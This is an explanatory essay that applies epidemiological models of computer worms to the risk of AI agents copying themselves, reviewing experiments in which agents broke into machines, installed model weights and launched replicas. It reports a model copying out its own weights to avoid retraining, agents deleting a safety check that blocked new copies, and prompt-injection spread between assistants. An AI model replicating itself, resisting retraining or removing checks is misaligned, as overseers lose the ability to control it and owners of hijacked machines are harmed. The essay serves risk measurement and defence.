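# What the spread of computer worms implies for measuring AI self-replication risk

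## Computer worms, self-copying AI agents and sustained spread

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Researchers have studied how worms spread since the 1980s. Since 2025 they have asked the same question about AI agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them run commands and use other programs. Several groups have shown that such an agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, but this does not establish whether the copies would keep multiplying outside a laboratory.

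Making one copy is a capability of the agent, and a test on a single prepared machine can detect it. Sustained spread, in which copies keep producing further copies, also depends on the agent's surroundings, especially the supply of susceptible hosts. A host is a computer or device on which a copy runs or could run. It is susceptible if a copy can reach it, break into it and use it, and if it does not already carry one.

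*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives an example from the Morris worm of 1988. While the worm was overloading computers at universities across the United States, it made 210 attempts to break into machines at the University of Pennsylvania over about twelve hours. None of those machines was susceptible, so every attempt failed. The same program had got into a gateway machine at Berkeley an hour before the first attempt at Pennsylvania.

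### From Xerox PARC to the Morris worm

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs uncontrolled through a computer network. Shoch and Hupp (1982) borrowed it in *The "Worm" Programs* for their experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. Their worm was a single computation spread over several machines, with a target number to occupy. When one part stopped responding, the others looked for an idle machine and loaded the program there.

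A worm could spread only to idle Altos that accepted its request to restart, because nothing could force a restart over the network. Even so, Shoch and Hupp thought that controlling growth was the biggest problem in managing worms. They once left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. It could still load itself onto idle computers, but each one crashed at once, so the worm stayed below its target size and kept searching for more. They halted it with an emergency stop signal they had built in. Later they added a monitoring program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a limit.

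If their guess is right, the corrupted worm took over machine after machine without producing one working copy. That matters for counting. Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs independently and "can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines", and a count of machines reached can be far higher than a count of working versions. (A virus, in the same scheme, attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does.)

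The Morris worm, written by Robert T. Morris, had no such cooperation and broke into machines through software flaws and weak passwords. It first ran at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988, when the Internet had just over 60,000 computers. It could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running certain versions of Unix. By midnight it had reached Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah, among others, and it infected some machines so many times that they stopped working. Programmers at Berkeley had interim countermeasures ready early the next morning, but the news travelled slowly, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried it. Staff at Purdue found that machines with the first patch had been reinfected.

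GAO, the US government's audit office, estimated in *Computer Security* (1989) that the 1988 Morris worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, at most about a tenth of the network. University experts had cleared most sites within two days. The worm was as capable on the second day as on the first, but there were fewer unpatched machines to infect and many more people working to remove it.

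### What an AI agent needs in order to run elsewhere

Copying an AI agent requires much more than copying a worm. The agent's core is a trained model, which is made up of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce output, called inference, takes a machine with enough memory, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A replica, meaning a working copy that can act on its own, needs access to the weights, a harness and a suitable host. It also needs either credentials, such as a password, to get onto that host or money to rent it.

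*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The largest model that copied itself, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two smaller models in the same family each ran on one. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers that an agent can both reach and break into. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm across a network.

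Agents don't have to send the weights with every copy, though. Some of the Palisade agents downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Copies can also use a model running on another machine. In the laboratory worm built for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), copies on weak devices sent their queries to infected machines that had GPUs. The number of machines that can host a copy may therefore be much larger than the number that can run the model.

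The weights of commercial models stay on the developer's servers, so when Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models installed Qwen on the target instead of themselves. Opus 4.6 was much better at the task than Qwen, so its success rate is weak evidence of what the next generation of copies could do.

The hardware requirement is also falling. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report tests at Anthropic in which a model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They forecast that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as cheap Android TV boxes, perhaps slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. The forecast assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. Models of up to 30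 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, in a simplified test.

### Three routes to another copy

An agent can break into machines, as the Morris worm did. Agents in the Palisade and Guan experiments both did this. The number of available hosts then depends on how many machines have flaws the agent can exploit, and owners reduce that number when they patch.

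An agent that earns or steals money can also rent a server and install itself there without breaking into anything. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an informal essay by a researcher at the evaluation group ARC Evals, treats this as a central case, in which the agent has to make more money than it spends on upkeep and computing. Patching doesn't stop this kind of spread, which is limited by the agent's income, the price of computing and the willingness of providers to keep serving the account.

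The third route is prompt-borne spread, in which a malicious instruction passes between AI agents that are already running, without copying a model. Each agent has its own model and computer, so memory and GPU requirements don't limit the spread, because each victim's owner has already met them. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this on copies of a widely used agent system, using five different language models, and found that 63% of attacks succeeded overall and that the instruction kept spreading over several hops. By Spafford's definitions, this is arguably closer to a virus than a worm, since the instruction needs an agent to carry it out.

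An agent can combine these routes, for example by paying for servers with the proceeds of cybercrime. But figures for one route are of little use for estimating another. A 63% success rate among agents that read each other's messages, for instance, doesn't show how often an agent could take over a GPU server.

### Whether an agent can copy itself, and whether it tries

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Their experiments measured capability by prompting the agent to break in and copy itself, but propensity still affected the results. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs on the first target and produced a working replica in 9 of the other 47. Its success rate was therefore 19% excluding refusals and 7% across all runs.

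Which figure to use depends on who starts the spread. A person who launches an AI worm can retry after a refusal or start again if the first copies die out, and Air and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away. The 19% figure is therefore more relevant for a launched worm. For an agent acting on its own initiative, willingness matters most, and every generation of copies must be willing. The same Qwen model refused in none of 114 runs at the second step of the Palisade chain and in 327 of 421 at the third, so a line of copies could end because of a refusal as well as a technical failure.

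The evidence on whether AI models will try to replicate themselves is mixed, and much of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. They also cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. An agent acting alone on a company's servers would also have to get its weights out or rebuild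 them first, whereas a human attacker can start with a downloaded model. Watkins considers criminals with AI agents a more realistic near-term worry than agents acting alone. Present evidence supports that view, though this could change as developers train agents for longer and more independent work.

### Where the worry came from

Concern about self-copying agents took its current form in 2023, when ARC Evals, which later became METR, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The paper introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for the ability of agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". It tested only ability, not inclination, and an agent could meet the definition without escaping its developer's control. The agents of the time completed only the easiest tasks. METR later developed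 a scenario, which it called "rogue replication", in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown.

The essay on ARA proposes a way to turn the idea into a threshold. It describes an agent in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, its own weights and harness, and some money. The threshold is whether the agent could fund and create replicas with roughly the same starting resources. Laboratories cannot directly test whether a system would avoid shutdown for years or gather billions of dollars, so the essay makes simplifying assumptions. One is that the agent only has to go from one copy to a few, "and we assume this scales to many copies."

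This assumption is sensible for ruling out danger, because an agent that cannot make a few copies under favourable conditions will not make thousands under hostile ones. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, follows similar logic by testing separate parts of replication, such as obtaining resources and staying on a machine for long periods. According to AISI, models that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but success on every task does not guarantee that they can. Once agents in 2026 began to produce working copies that produced further copies, tests of this kind could no longer rule much out, and conclusions about danger depended on the assumption that a few copies scale to many.

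Meanwhile, companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic at first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

### What decides whether copies keep multiplying

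Whether a program that can copy itself keeps spreading depends on six factors. Spafford's chronology and GAO's figures on the Morris worm provide at least partial evidence about each.

| Factor | What it measures | In the Morris worm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often a copy tries to create another | 210 tries at the University of Pennsylvania in about 12 hours |
| Success per attempt | The share of tries that yield a working copy | None of those 210 |
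| Available hosts | How many machines could run a copy | Two kinds of machine, on a network of just over 60,000 computers |
| Reach | Which hosts a copy can contact from where it is | Mail links between two large networks, Arpanet and Milnet, closed for almost 24 hours |
| Time until removal | How long a host goes on spreading copies | Most sites clean within 2 days |
| Generation time | The time from the start of one copy to the start of the copies it makes | At least two generations in roughly the first 90 minutes |

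Sustained spread depends on the combination of these factors. Suppose that an agent needs an hour for each attempt, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that owners clean an infected host after two days. Each copy then gets 48 attempts and makes 0.48 new copies on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. Because it is below 1, the agent eventually dies out, even though it can copy itself. If owners take a week to clean the host, each copy gets 168 attempts and makes 1.68 new copies on average, so the number of copies grows as long as the agent can find susceptible hosts.

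## The reproduction number and the threshold for sustained spread

The agent in the example above makes either 0.48 or 1.68 new copies in its lifetime, depending on how soon owners clean its host. This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of susceptible hosts, which is roughly true only while few of them are infected. Models of worm outbreaks drop this assumption. A simple and influential model was based on the outbreak of Code Red, a worm that infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001.

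### Growth without removal

Code Red picked Internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever machine it found there. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, an email to a security mailing list, derived a formula for its growth within hours of the main outbreak, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, published the model in full. Let K be the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds and infects per hour at the start, and let a be the share of vulnerable hosts that already carry the worm. An infected host keeps hitting vulnerable machines at the same rate, but a share a of those hits now land on machines that already have a copy. It therefore makes only K(1 − a) new infections an hour. Adding up over all infected hosts gives

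da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The solution is the logistic curve. Growth is exponential at first, then slows as uninfected hosts become hard to find, and stops when none are left.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the probes arriving each hour at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Hourly probes rose from under 14,000 at eight in the morning to more than 520,000 at two in the afternoon. The best fit was K = 1.8, which means the number of infected hosts doubled about every 23 minutes. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted infected hosts instead of probes, using monitors on large blocks of mostly unused addresses. They found 359,104 in less than 14 hours, and their fit gave K = 1.6 with 360,000 vulnerable hosts. The measured curve falls below the model near the top. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) attributes this to people repairing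 or isolating hosts during the day and to the worm's built-in stop at midnight UTC.

A version of Code Red that appeared a week earlier had infected few machines. It used the same flaw and nearly the same code, but every copy worked through the same sequences of addresses. Later copies mostly retried machines that the first copy had already tried, so all the copies together made about K new infections an hour, however many there were. As Staniford pointed out, this gives slow, linear growth. Testing a single copy of each version in a laboratory would have given the same K for both.

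### Adding removal

In the logistic model an infected host stays infected for good, so any worm with K above zero eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. Real owners clean, patch, block or switch off their computers. Let γ be the removal rate, the share of infected hosts that stop spreading per hour. A copy then lasts 1/γ hours on average, and the number of infected hosts grows only while K(1 − a) is greater than γ. At the start, when a is close to zero, each copy makes

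R0 = K / γ

new copies in its lifetime. R0 is the reproduction number when nearly all hosts are still uninfected. As the worm uses up hosts, the current value R falls below R0. The threshold is R = 1. A worm that starts below it dies out, and one that starts above it can grow until it has infected enough hosts to bring R down to 1.

K can be broken down further. Paxson (2017), in *Malware*, a university lecture, gives the example of a worm that scans 250 addresses per unit of time when 2% of addresses run a vulnerable server, so that its contact rate is 5. For any worm that probes addresses at random,

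R0 = (probes per second × vulnerable hosts) / (addresses × removal rate per second)

R0 depends on the worm's speed, the number of vulnerable hosts, and the rate at which owners clean up infected machines. Only the speed is a property of the worm itself. Doubling the speed, doubling the number of vulnerable hosts, or halving the cleanup rate would each raise R0 by the same amount.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM derived a threshold of this kind for computer viruses in 1991. In their model, a virus becomes widespread only if infected machines pass it on faster than owners cure them. Their 1993 paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, compares this idea with records from a large population of PCs. It reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident, partly because many were below the threshold. All known viruses could copy themselves,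 so this is good evidence that the ability to self-replicate is a poor predictor of spread. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) remarked in a later overview, *Computer Viruses*, that technical accounts usually focused on the structure and function of individual viruses, which they considered useful but limited.

Researchers have begun to apply the same formula to prompt-borne spread between AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) multiplies the success rate per message by the number of agents that receive it. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model tested passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. That calculation leaves out the removal rate. *AgentWorm* includes one and calculates an R0 of 21 to 32 for agents with five contacts each, assuming that owners reset 5% of infected agents per cycle of interaction. The same formula gives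 1.6 to 2.4 if owners reset 50%, and 0.7 to 1.0 if they reset 80%. Whether the attack would spread at all therefore depends on the reset rate, which, unlike the success rates, nobody has measured.

### Code Red worked through

Moore and colleagues observed that infected hosts probed roughly 11 addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts among 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses, one probe in 11,930 should reach a vulnerable host. Each copy should therefore infect about 3.3 hosts an hour at the start, but the fit to the outbreak gives 1.6, about half that.

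Removal would lower the fitted figure, because a growth curve shows K minus γ. But removal would explain the whole gap only if owners had stopped the average copy after about 35 minutes, and Moore and colleagues report that only a few of the machines infected early stopped probing before the last hour of the day. A delay of nearly half an hour between infection and first probe would also explain the gap, but newly infected machines started probing almost at once.

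More likely, one of the inputs is too high. Many of the infected machines were on home or dial-up connections, and Moore and colleagues describe wide variation in connection speed and machine load, so the average host may have probed more slowly than 11 addresses a second. A rate of 5.3 a second would match the fit. A simulation of Code Red in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005), discussed below, uses 6 a second, which gives K = 1.8, though the paper offers that rate only as an illustration. The 360,000 hosts also may not all have been on at once, since many seem to have been office computers that people shut down in the evening.

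The published data don't settle which explanation is right. The fitted value is probably more reliable, since it comes from the outbreak itself and two groups got similar answers from different measurements. A twofold error is notable when researchers had taken the worm's code apart and could count its probes. Estimates of R0 for AI agents, which multiply laboratory success rates by guesses about the outside world, could easily be further off.

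The second outbreak has a similar mismatch. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues fitted K = 0.7 and concluded that the number of vulnerable hosts had fallen to a little under 40% of the July figure after owners patched many of them. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, or 77% of the July count. K evidently isn't simply proportional to the number of hosts a monitor eventually records.

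The critical host count is the number of vulnerable hosts at which R0 equals 1. Below it, a worm cannot sustain itself. The count depends on how long a copy lasts, and the lifetimes below are illustrative assumptions. In July no copy of Code Red could have spread for a full day, because the worm stopped spreading at midnight, about 14 hours after its release.

| Assumed lifetime of a copy | R0 with 360,000 vulnerable hosts | Critical host count at K = 3.3 | Critical host count at K = 1.6 |
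|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 10 to 20 | 18,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 day | 38 to 80 | 4,500 | 9,400 |
| 1 week | 270 to 560 | 650 | 1,300 |

If copies of Code Red lasted a day, owners would have had to patch at least 97% of the vulnerable machines to bring R0 below the threshold of 1. They patched more than half of them before August, which slowed the worm a great deal but, on the same assumption, left R0 at about 17.

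These critical counts apply only to a worm that probes blindly. An AI agent that looks for suitable machines before trying to break in would waste fewer attempts, so it might sustain itself on far fewer hosts. For such an agent, K depends mostly on how long it takes to find and take over each host, and less on the density of vulnerable machines.

### Reproduction number, growth rate and final size

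R0 is a count per lifetime, so it doesn't by itself determine how fast a worm spreads. In the model above, the early growth rate is γ(R0 − 1). Suppose two worms both have an R0 of 2, but copies of one last a day on average and copies of the other last a month. The first doubles about every 17 hours and the second about every three weeks. The growth rate alone doesn't determine R0 either. Code Red's doubling time is known to within a few minutes, but its R0 could be anywhere from about 10 to several hundred, depending on how long a copy would have lasted.

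The share of vulnerable hosts that a worm infects depends on R0 and on whether owners patch the machines they clean. If they patch each machine as they clean it, so that none is infected twice, the worm eventually reaches about 58% of vulnerable hosts at R0 = 1.5 and 80% at R0 = 2. If they clean machines without patching them, infection settles at a steady level of 1 − 1/R0, which is a third of hosts at 1.5 and half at 2. The number of infected hosts also depends on the size of the pool, so an agent with an R0 of 5 in a pool of 300 usable GPU servers can't occupy more than 300.

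R can be above 1 without noticeable exponential growth, as an experiment with AI assistants shows. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated office workers exchanged files that their assistants read and wrote, and a malicious instruction spread through the files. The larger tests had 30 assistants each, three of which received an infected file at the start. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The instruction reached between 60% and 100% of assistants, depending mainly on the model. The number infected rose roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because assistants didn't often open an infected file.

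Every infected host except the first has exactly one parent, so the average number of offspring over a complete outbreak is always just under 1, even for Code Red, which infected 359,000 hosts. An estimate of R0 therefore has to come from early copies, before they have infected a noticeable share of the hosts. But a replication test with five target machines can run out of uninfected machines within two generations.

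### Chance in the first generations

*AgentWorm* states that any R0 above 1 "guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak." This is true of averages over many copies, but an outbreak that starts from one copy can die out by chance before there are that many.

The standard tool for this stage is a branching process, in which each copy independently produces a random number of offspring. If the offspring follow a Poisson distribution, which is what results when every copy makes many attempts with the same small chance of success, the probability q that a single introduction dies out satisfies

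q = e^(−R0(1 − q))

A line of copies dies out only if every offspring of the first copy starts a line that also dies out. This is certain when R0 is 1 or less, and happens about 42% of the time at R0 = 1.5 and about 20% of the time at R0 = 2.

Uneven spreading makes early extinction more likely. If owners find infected hosts at random times, some copies last much longer than others, and the chance of extinction rises to 67% at R0 = 1.5 and 50% at R0 = 2. In a more extreme case, nine copies in ten produce nothing and the tenth produces 20. The average is still 2, but a single introduction dies out about 92% of the time. Early extinction gives less protection against repeated launches. With Poisson offspring and an R0 of 1.5, the chance that ten separate launches all fail is about 1 in 6,000, though in the extreme case it is still 43%. Early extinction is therefore a much smaller obstacle for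 an attacker who can keep relaunching a worm than for an agent that escapes once.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Much of this unevenness would appear even if all assistants were equally infectious. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) studies the trees formed by recording which host directly infected which. In the simplest such tree, every infected host is equally likely to infect the next one. Early hosts then have longer to spread the worm, half of all hosts infect no one, and the top 20% cause about 65% of infections. The pooled figures for AI assistants are only slightly more concentrated. Individual runs give better evidence that some assistants are more infectious than others. In one run, a single file written by one assistant directly infected 14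 others. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others read in its run.

### Outbreaks below the threshold

A worm with R0 below 1 still makes copies. One initial copy produces an average of R0 copies in the next generation, R0² in the one after that, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R0) including the first. The total is 2 at R0 = 0.5 and 10 at R0 = 0.9. Individual totals vary widely around this average. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.9, about 41% of introductions produce no further copies, and nearly 2% pass 100 copies before they die out. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* similarly points out that large outbreaks of disease can occur even with R0 below 1 when some people infect many more others than most do. Such outbreaks still die out even if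 conditions don't change.

Chains of copies are hard to interpret. If an AI agent in a test starts a chain of copies that reaches ten before it stops, that result would be ordinary for an agent with an R0 of 0.9, but it could also come from an agent with an R0 of 2 and some bad luck. Telling the two apart takes many independent runs, or a count of the offspring of each copy.

Sellke and colleagues used a branching process to design a defence. They noticed that for a worm that probes at random, the number of offspring depends on how many probes a copy makes in total, not how fast it makes them. One address in 11,930 was vulnerable to Code Red, so the worm was certain to die out if no infected host made more than 11,930 probes. At 11 probes a second, a copy reaches that limit in 18 minutes. For Slammer, a worm from 2003 with about 120,000 vulnerable hosts, the limit is 35,791.

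They proposed counting the different addresses each computer contacts over a period of weeks and taking a computer offline for inspection when it reaches a limit set below the threshold. With a limit of 10,000, Code Red's R0 falls to about 0.84. Starting from ten infected hosts, the outbreak reaches 58 hosts on average and stays below 360 with 99% probability. Two simulated runs with identical starting conditions ended at 55 and about 300 hosts. Ordinary users would hardly notice such a limit. Over 30 days, 97% of 1,645 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

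Unlike limits on speed, the scheme works equally well against slow worms. But it depends on each attempt being very unlikely to succeed. An AI agent that succeeds once in every hundred attempts passes the threshold at its 101st attempt, and a cap low enough to prevent this would also catch some ordinary computers.

### What the models assume

All of these formulas treat hosts as identical. Code Red's hosts ranged from well-connected servers to home computers on dial-up lines, and a single K averages over them. Averaging introduces little error if fast hosts are no more likely than slow ones to get infected, but R0 is higher than the averaged value if the machines that are easiest to infect are also the best at spreading the worm. This could matter for AI agents, since a replica on a data-centre GPU may work much faster than one on a household device.

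The models also assume random mixing, in which an infected host is equally likely to contact any other host. On a real network, the threshold depends on which hosts connect to each other. Staniford and colleagues said that their model was hard to extend to Code Red II, a separate worm that preferred addresses near its own.

The third assumption is that behaviour stays fixed throughout the outbreak. Even simple worms can break this assumption. According to Paxson, Slammer's growth fell below the logistic curve because its copies sent 55 million probes a second and the Internet ran out of capacity to carry them. AI agents could depart much further from the assumption, since an agent may improve with experience, refuse partway through, or install a model weaker than itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests.

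Agents might also help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, first model agents that act independently and find the usual threshold: the population, whatever its size, grows if each agent's chance of success is greater than the loss rate divided by the number of agents that a success adds. They then let agents cooperate on a shared attempt, with a chance of success that rises with their number. A small group can then be below the threshold while a large group of the same agents is above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In their example, a group of 16 shrinks because it succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to maintain its numbers, but a group of more than about 463 would grow.

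If this is right, R0 measured on one or a few agents could seriously underestimate R0 for thousands. The critical size of 463 shouldn't be given much weight, though, because it depends on a parameter for how much each doubling of the group helps, which Crawley and Tanaka chose for illustration. Doubling that parameter lowers the critical size to about 86, and halving it raises the critical size to about 13,000. Their model also assumes that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, and that hosts never become scarce. They present it as a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. As a consistency check, they use OpenAI's published multi-agent data on cybersecurity tasks, which stop at 16 agents.

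## How often an attempt yields a working copy that can copy itself

The first version of Code Red made complete, working copies of itself but spread slowly. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, an account by a research group that measures Internet traffic, attributes this to the worm's fixed random seed. Programs usually compute random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers, so every copy of the worm worked through the same list of addresses. The version that infected 359,000 machines a week later used a random seed.

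Later copies of version 1 could reinfect machines that had been rebooted, but they hardly ever reached new ones. Rebooting removed the worm, which lived only in memory, but left the machine vulnerable and its address on the list. Since each new copy started again from the top of the list, CAIDA considers reinfection likely.

### Success per attempt and copying fidelity

An attempt to make a copy has four steps: finding a weakness in the target, gaining access, installing the copy and starting it running. The success rate s is the product of the rates at each step, counting only attempts that completed the step before:

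s = (find) × (gain access) × (install) × (start)

If each of four steps works 80% of the time, the whole attempt works 41% of the time. A model can therefore score well on the separate steps, which AISI measures in RepliBench, and still have only a modest success rate overall.

Sustained spread also requires that the copy can do the same again. Let s₁ be the success rate of the original, s₂ that of its copies, and so on, and suppose that each copy makes n attempts before its owner removes it. The average number of copies in generation g is then

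(n × s₁) × (n × s₂) × … × (n × s_g)

Copying fidelity here means a copy's success rate divided by its parent's. It equals 1 if copies are as good at copying as their parents. It was close to zero for version 1 of Code Red, at least for infecting new machines.

Low fidelity can be hard to notice in early generations. Suppose an agent and each of its copies make 20 attempts, and the success rate starts at 19% and halves with each generation. The agent makes 3.8 copies on average, and those copies make 7.2 in total. The next three generations have 6.9, 3.3 and 0.8 copies, and the outbreak ends at about 23 agents, including the original. A test that stopped after two generations would show only the growth.

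An AI agent may also fail against a machine and then succeed on the next try, which was less likely with older worms. Code Red, for example, used one fixed method, so a machine that resisted it once would usually resist it again. An agent's success rate therefore depends on the target, the number of tries, and what the agent has learned between tries.

### An AI worm in a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested their AI worm in a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an openly downloadable model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a poor password. They counted a break-in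 as successful only if the agent gained full administrator control, which is more than it needs to copy itself.

| Stage | Success rate | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the weakness | 82% | 31.3 |
| Gaining administrator control | 44% | 23.1 hosts |
| Launching a copy after gaining control | 88% | 20.4 hosts |

The worm reached 5.1 generations of copies on average and seven at most. Because agents could alter their own software, Guan and colleagues inspected each machine for signs of a running copy in addition to checking the worm's logs.

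The paper reports a 44% success rate over all attempts, but its counts for individual hosts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The two figures would roughly agree if the 44% covered only the 82% of attempts in which the agent had already identified the weakness, since 44% of 82% is 36%. Based on the host counts, the worm needed about three attempts for each new copy.

Success rates varied widely around this average from host to host. Agents took control of one machine in all 15 attempts and of another in only 1 of 54. They succeeded in 19 of 310 attempts (6%) on the six hardest machines and in 46% of attempts on the other 27. Since agents take over the easy machines first, the remaining targets are harder, and the average success rate declines during an outbreak even if the agents don't change. A short test will therefore tend to give a higher rate than a long one.

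In 66% of failed break-ins, the agent had found the weakness and chosen a suitable approach but made mistakes in carrying it out. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes, which seems likely. The agents could also exploit flaws that became public only after the model was trained, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts on three hosts with such flaws.

The 88% rate for launching a copy partly reflects tools that the researchers wrote. The agents often made errors when they set up software on a new machine, so the tools handled most of the job and left the model to deal with problems. This setup is realistic for a worm that a person builds and releases, because people who write ordinary worms also write the copying code in advance. The rate is less informative about an agent that starts copying itself on its own initiative and has no such tools.

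### Copies that run their own model

All the copies in the 15 main runs sent their queries to a pool of GPUs that the researchers ran outside the simulated network, and none installed the model. To find out whether a copy could bring its own model, Guan and colleagues separately tested the agent on the five machines designated as GPU hosts, giving it administrator access from the start. The agent got the model running and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). When the copy could use a model already running elsewhere, the agent succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%).

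In the main runs, agents took control of those five machines in 56 of 108 attempts. Multiplying that rate by 68.8% suggests that about 36% of attempts on a GPU host would produce a copy with its own model. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that installing the model is a moderate obstacle once an agent has found and broken into a suitable machine.

### Whether later copies were as capable

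A worm that reaches five generations makes copies that can copy themselves. The number of generations doesn't show whether later copies succeeded about as often as earlier ones, but there are good reasons to expect that they did in this experiment. All copies ran nearly the same software and used the same model from the same pool. New copies also received a list of the remaining targets from their parents, and all copies shared the passwords they found.

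Later copies may even have had an advantage. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* quotes David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who didn't work on the experiment, as saying that "because this is AI powered, it can learn." Information accumulated during the runs, but the model didn't change, and the researchers didn't instruct the agents to improve themselves. Agents did occasionally rewrite their own software. In early experiments, a safety check sometimes stopped new copies from starting on certain systems, and several times the parent removed the check and tried again successfully.

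Success rates for different copies are not independent, because one discovery can raise all of them at once. In one run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, the researchers had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found the file and shared the passwords, and the worm spread rapidly through the network. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one that they missed, and that copy spread through the network again.

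### Why growth was roughly linear

In the main runs, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Unusually for a worm, the number of copies rose roughly in a straight line, by about three a day, before levelling off. If every copy had made three new copies a day, the worm would have reached half the network in about one day, according to the logistic model.

The shared GPU pool is probably the main reason. It served all 15 runs at once and could handle about ten queries at a time for each, while a single target took hundreds of queries. A run had the same computing capacity whether it had two copies or twenty, and all the copies' queries travelled back through the first machine. Extra copies therefore added little to the number of attempts, much as in version 1 of Code Red, though for a different reason. Guan and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They attribute the later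 slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining hosts.

The small network may have contributed too, because agents reserved their targets so that no two agents would attack the same target. A worm that really took over GPUs would gain capacity as it spread, so its growth could accelerate. It could also start more slowly than in these runs, since a single GPU would have to do all the work at first.

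The results don't give a reproduction number. The average run had 0.95 offspring per copy, but over a whole outbreak that figure is always just under 1. Nobody removed infected machines, so the copies had no natural lifetime over which to count offspring, and the seven-day limit was the researchers' choice. The worm had also nearly run out of hosts by the end. A constant R of about 1.5 would produce 20.4 copies in five generations, but the same worm might have had a higher R on a network of 300 equally vulnerable machines and would have had a lower one on a network of ten.

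The published diagrams of which copy launched which are more useful because they show how many copies the earliest ones launched, though the shared pool distorts those counts too.

### Palisade's results by model

By contrast, the Palisade study's targets were easier to break into, and its agents had to do more of the copying themselves. Air and colleagues gave each agent one target, a web application with a single simple weakness and no defences. The agent had to break in, find login details, copy a model and its harness to the machine, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new model answered queries.

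| Model | Working replicas, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
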